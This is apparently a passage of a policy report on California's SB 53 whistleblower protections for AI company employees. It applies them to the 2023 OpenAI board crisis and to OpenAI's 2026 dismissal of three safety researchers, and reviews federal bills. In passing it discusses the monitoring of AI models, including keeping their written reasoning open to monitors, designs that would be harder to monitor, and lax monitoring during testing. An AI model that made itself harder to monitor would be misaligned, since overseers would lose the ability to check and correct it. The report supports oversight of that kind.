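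Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, and the rules of proof favour them. An employee must show that protected activity was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The court can award attorney's fees to a successful employee and issue a temporary order while the case continues. When deciding whether to issue the order, the court must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees. An appeal does not suspend the order.

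The government's penalties are much weaker. LawAI puts the maximum fine for violating the whistleblower protections at $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's disclosure rules. A $10,000 fine is negligible for a company with over $500 million in revenue, so deterrence depends mostly on employees' willingness to sue.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
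|---|---|---|
| Who may report a danger that involves no violation | Employees, corporate officers, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| How serious the danger must be | Unreasonable risk of mass casualties, $500 million in damage from certain causes, or comparable harm | Specific and substantial danger from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
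| Outside recipients | Attorney General, Labor Commissioner | Attorney General, federal authorities |
| Internal recipients named in the ban on retaliation | None | Superiors, and covered employees who can investigate or correct the problem |
| Who must run an anonymous channel | Every developer of a covered model | Large frontier developers only |

SB 53 protects fewer people than SB 1047 would have, but it is more explicit about employees who raise a concern with a manager first.

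### What the legislature cut, and how critics judge the result

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, first proposed a broader SB 53. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments to address opponents' concerns removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Another change broadened the protections by lowering the threshold for a reportable risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in the March 2025 draft, which LegiPlex summarises, to more than 50 in the final law.

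Dropping contractors from the law's protection matters because AI companies often hire outsiders to look for dangers. The committee warned that auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, would have no protection under the chapter. Yet SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The outsiders a company hires for their independence therefore have less protection than its own safety staff. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility. The word "illusion" is fair for contractors but overstates the case overall, because the law created new violations that every employee can report.

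Anthropic supported the bill and praised its "clear whistleblower protections" for reports of violations and substantial dangers. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. They argued that California already had robust whistleblower law, that one industry should not have its own version, and that existing law deliberately protected reports of illegal acts so that everyone knew what was covered. They also cited the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but its whistleblower section mainly concerns fraud against shareholders.

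The trade groups' first argument does not address the dangers that worried Toner and Saunders, which were not illegal. Protecting reports of such dangers is not unusual. LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and that significant harm to even one person can qualify.

Their objection to vague wording is stronger. The groups wrote that researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk, so people will interpret "specific and substantial danger" differently. LawAI, which wants broader protection, also thinks the standard is hard to apply and fears that the uncertainty will discourage whistleblowers. An employee would have to estimate the probable casualties from an unprecedented event before knowing whether it was safe to speak. A lower threshold would help, because it is easier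 to judge whether a model might seriously hurt someone than whether it might hurt more than 50 people at once.

LawAI also doubts that the reports SB 53 protects will lead to action. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The Attorney General may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but the public has no right to see them under the state's public records law. SB 1047 would have let officials publish a complaint, with sensitive details removed, if they thought this served the public interest. Under SB 53, the public will get annual summaries without names, starting in 2027.

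### Has California amended the chapter?

Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025), a June 2026 copy of the chapter's definitions, lists only the original 2025 act in its legislative history. Newsom signed more AI laws on 30 September 2026, including new worker protections, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The June copy predates these laws, so it cannot show whether any of them changed the whistleblower chapter. But a California law signed in September normally takes effect the following January unless it is an urgency measure, so the 2025 text should govern what companies did to their employees during 2026.

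## Would California's law have helped in November 2023, or when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026?

A person has a retaliation claim under SB 53 only if the law protects them, they reported a subject it covers to a recipient it recognises, and their employer punished them for the report. Without all of these, they have no claim under the new chapter, however serious their concern.

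### The 2023 dismissal as a hypothetical case

SB 53 did not exist in November 2023, so applying it to Altman's dismissal is hypothetical. It also requires assuming that OpenAI was a large frontier developer, which it probably was not, because the test uses the previous year's revenue and ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022.

LawAI notes that some whistleblower laws cover board members, but SB 53 and the rest of California's Labor Code do not. As outside directors, Toner and McCauley would have had no remedy under either if they had lost their seats for going to the Attorney General. But the directors' main problem was a lack of reliable information, and protecting their own reports would not have solved it.

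Sutskever, who wrote the memo accusing Altman of lying, was an employee as well as a director. SB 53 protects an employee's reports to a person with authority over them, so it would probably cover a report to the board, which was at the top of the company. It would less clearly cover a private note to one outside director, since directors normally exercise their authority together.

If Altman had dismissed Sutskever over the memo, the new chapter would probably have given Sutskever no claim, because of the memo's subject. Lying to colleagues and setting executives against one another do not amount to a catastrophic risk, and a lack of candour does not in itself violate SB 53. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but LawAI describes this as a ban on publishing them, which would not cover a chief executive who misleads his directors in private. A lawyer might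 argue that section 1102.5 applied because such conduct breached the duties an officer owes a charity, but that argument would not depend on SB 53.

A safety employee who learned that a model was about to skip the deployment safety board would have a better case. No law required that review in 2023. Under SB 53, skipping it would be a violation if the company's published safety framework promised it. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe this had happened could report it, even if the model later proved harmless. If the framework did not mention the review, the employee would need evidence of a catastrophic danger, and no trial witness described GPT-4 Turbo as that dangerous. The release in India would be harder to report, because Microsoft made it and OpenAI's framework might not have covered its partner's releases.

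If OpenAI had punished this employee for a protected report, she could have sued. The anonymous internal channel might have helped more, because its quarterly reports would have let Toner and McCauley ask about the skipped review instead of waiting for an executive to mention it.

SB 53 would not have prevented Altman's return as CEO. The board reversed its decision because employees threatened to resign and an investor offered them jobs. Whistleblower law stops neither, because it limits what an employer may do to a worker.

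### Why did OpenAI dismiss Korbak, Balesni and Wang?

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a programme manager, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

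OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. On 9 October it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave no details of what the researchers had done.

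The researchers gave more specific accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang said she heard that she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email.

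Korbak, Wang and Balesni answered the allegations in a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, published on 8 October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking information to the news site The Information about model designs that would be harder to monitor. They wrote that OpenAI was still working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Balesni had been seeking commitments from several AI companies to keep models' written reasoning open to monitoring. He had discussed this with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

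According to the same letter, Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. The researchers had also heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but wrote that OpenAI had never raised it with them.

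According to a later report, Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with another outsider, Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

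The disappearing messages do not settle the dispute, because they could equally have hidden a leak or erased evidence that there was none. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI had also let both METR and Redwood in for six days after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had therefore authorised some contact with both groups, though an invitation to examine one incident would not cover every private conversation.

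On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to outside safety groups. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

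The lawmakers asked for answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. By early December 2026, no public reply from OpenAI or lawsuit by the researchers had surfaced. In August, Representative Casar had led dozens of members of Congress in writing to OpenAI and Anthropic about security lapses. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) says that both companies answered, but neither was open enough for him.

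### Does SB 53 protect the three researchers?

All three were employees when OpenAI dismissed them, and probably "covered employees" under California's law. LawAI thinks the term includes most people whose work relates to AI safety. Korbak and Balesni have an especially good argument that they qualify, since both had helped investigate a major incident.

The researchers' contacts with METR and Greenblatt are much harder to protect. SB 53 does not cover reports to an outside evaluator, because an evaluator is neither a public authority nor a manager or colleague with the power to act on them. Even when a company hires an evaluator to investigate, the evaluator's staff do not become employees of the company. Section 1102.5 also protects employees who give information to a public body conducting an investigation, but METR and Redwood are private organisations.

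Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI, who reached the same conclusion. Bullock knew of no law that protected disclosures to private safety organisations. He added that this did not make the dismissals right, and that he would withhold judgement until more facts were known. California employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, so even an unfair dismissal is lawful unless a specific rule forbids it.

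The subject of the alleged disclosures is also uncertain. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A technical design alone is not evidence of a violation or a catastrophic danger. A general worry that models are becoming harder to monitor would probably be too vague, unless OpenAI had promised in its published framework to preserve monitoring and then broken that promise.

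Balesni might have a claim based on what he said inside the company. Board members and senior executives may well have had authority over him. If he told them about a violation or a qualifying danger, and this contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. It would presumably rely on the alleged mishandling of information. Korbak could make the same argument if he had raised such a concern with his managers. The joint letter describes no such report by Wang, only a mistake with an email account, which she promptly disclosed.

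The employees whose warnings executives reportedly dismissed before the Hugging Face breach are closer to typical whistleblowers. According to the House letter, which cites The New York Times, two employees said that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, and the executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. SB 53 covers reports to such executives, but it would have protected these warnings only if the employees reasonably believed that the poor monitoring broke the law or created a danger above SB 53's threshold. LawAI criticises SB 53 for not protecting employees who warn, even internally, that a critical safety incident might happen.

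By the time the dismissals became public, employees with evidence of a violation could take it to officials who were already investigating OpenAI. California's Attorney General had subpoenaed the company, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, had opened an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. Giving those officials the same information would have met the law's requirement about who receives it, but not necessarily the requirement about what it concerns.

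### The case for limits on disclosure

Bullock said that disclosures to private safety groups "probably shouldn't be" protected. His view carries some weight because his institute wants whistleblower protection to be broader in other ways. If the law protected disclosures to any group that called itself a safety organisation, each employee could decide who received a company's trade secrets. A company can require evaluators it hires to keep information confidential, but it has no such agreement with an outsider an employee chooses.

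Security is another reason for strict information rules, because details of a model's design, or of weaknesses in the controls around it, could help a thief or a hostile government. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. That arrest is not evidence against the three researchers, but it helps explain why OpenAI might enforce its rules strictly.

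Employees can also be wrong. A safety researcher may see one alarming test result without knowing about a later fix, or may interpret it differently from equally qualified colleagues. An official can check such a report in confidence before acting on it, but a correction cannot undo a disclosure to the press or a competitor.

These are good reasons to control where sensitive details go, but they do not justify stopping employees from telling public authorities about a danger. The reasons are also weaker if the authorities cannot understand what they receive. LawAI warns that the Attorney General and California's Office of Emergency Services both need access to specialists to assess AI risks. An employee may turn to METR because its staff can tell whether a concern is sound.

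Rules on disclosure also need to be clear. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, so that "no one has to guess" what is allowed. Koch (2026), writing with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, points out that Altman had endorsed "employee-like access" for independent evaluators less than three weeks before news of the dismissals. Koch and his co-writers, who support AI whistleblowers, argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for doing so. OpenAI disputes that account of its motives, but clear written rules would have made it easier to judge which side was right.

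### What Congress could change

The main federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a violation of law. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that the danger or violation existed, and could report it internally or externally. They would keep the right to go to court even if they had signed an arbitration clause before the dispute. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls it the strongest proposal so far.

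In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered an amendment that would add nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The amendment also covers contractors. It was still pending on 20 August 2026, as were the original bill and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft with its own whistleblower provisions.

Grassley's bill, unlike SB 53, sets no thresholds for casualties or damage. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach and warned a government body. Current law might not protect that employee, but the bill would if they reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific. The bill would help less if a company skipped a review of a model that seemed harmless. That case would still need a law like SB 53, which makes companies follow their own safety frameworks.

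Sayidali and colleagues also think the bill does not yet address every pressure that keeps AI insiders quiet. They cite Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. A ban on retaliation against current staff does little for someone in that position. They point to the securities rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, which eventually targeted the tactics companies used to buy silence.

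LawAI's criticisms of SB 53 also suggest protecting more people. It wants outside evaluators protected when they make reports or help with government investigations. It also notes that the European Union's whistleblower directive covers whistleblowers' family members, who may work in the same industry.

A narrower House bill would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at current or former employers under FTC jurisdiction, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The bill could help former AI employees who report deceptive safety claims. But because it concerns wrongdoing, it may not cover disclosures about dangers that break no law.

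None of these proposals clearly protects an employee who takes confidential information to a private evaluator. Employees might be safer speaking to the government evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act, who would be both technical experts and public officials. SB 53 would presumably treat them as part of a federal authority.

| Gap in the two cases | Grassley's bill and amendment | Government evaluators inside companies |
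|---|---|---|
| Dangers below SB 53's threshold | Covered if substantial and specific | No change to what the law protects |
| Contractors | Covered by the amendment | No change |
| Contact with private evaluators | Not clearly covered | Staff could go to an official expert instead |
| A chief executive who misleads the board | Not covered without a violation or danger | Officials could check safety claims themselves |
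| Staff and investors who reverse a board's decision | No effect | No effect on the board, but officials would keep their own powers |
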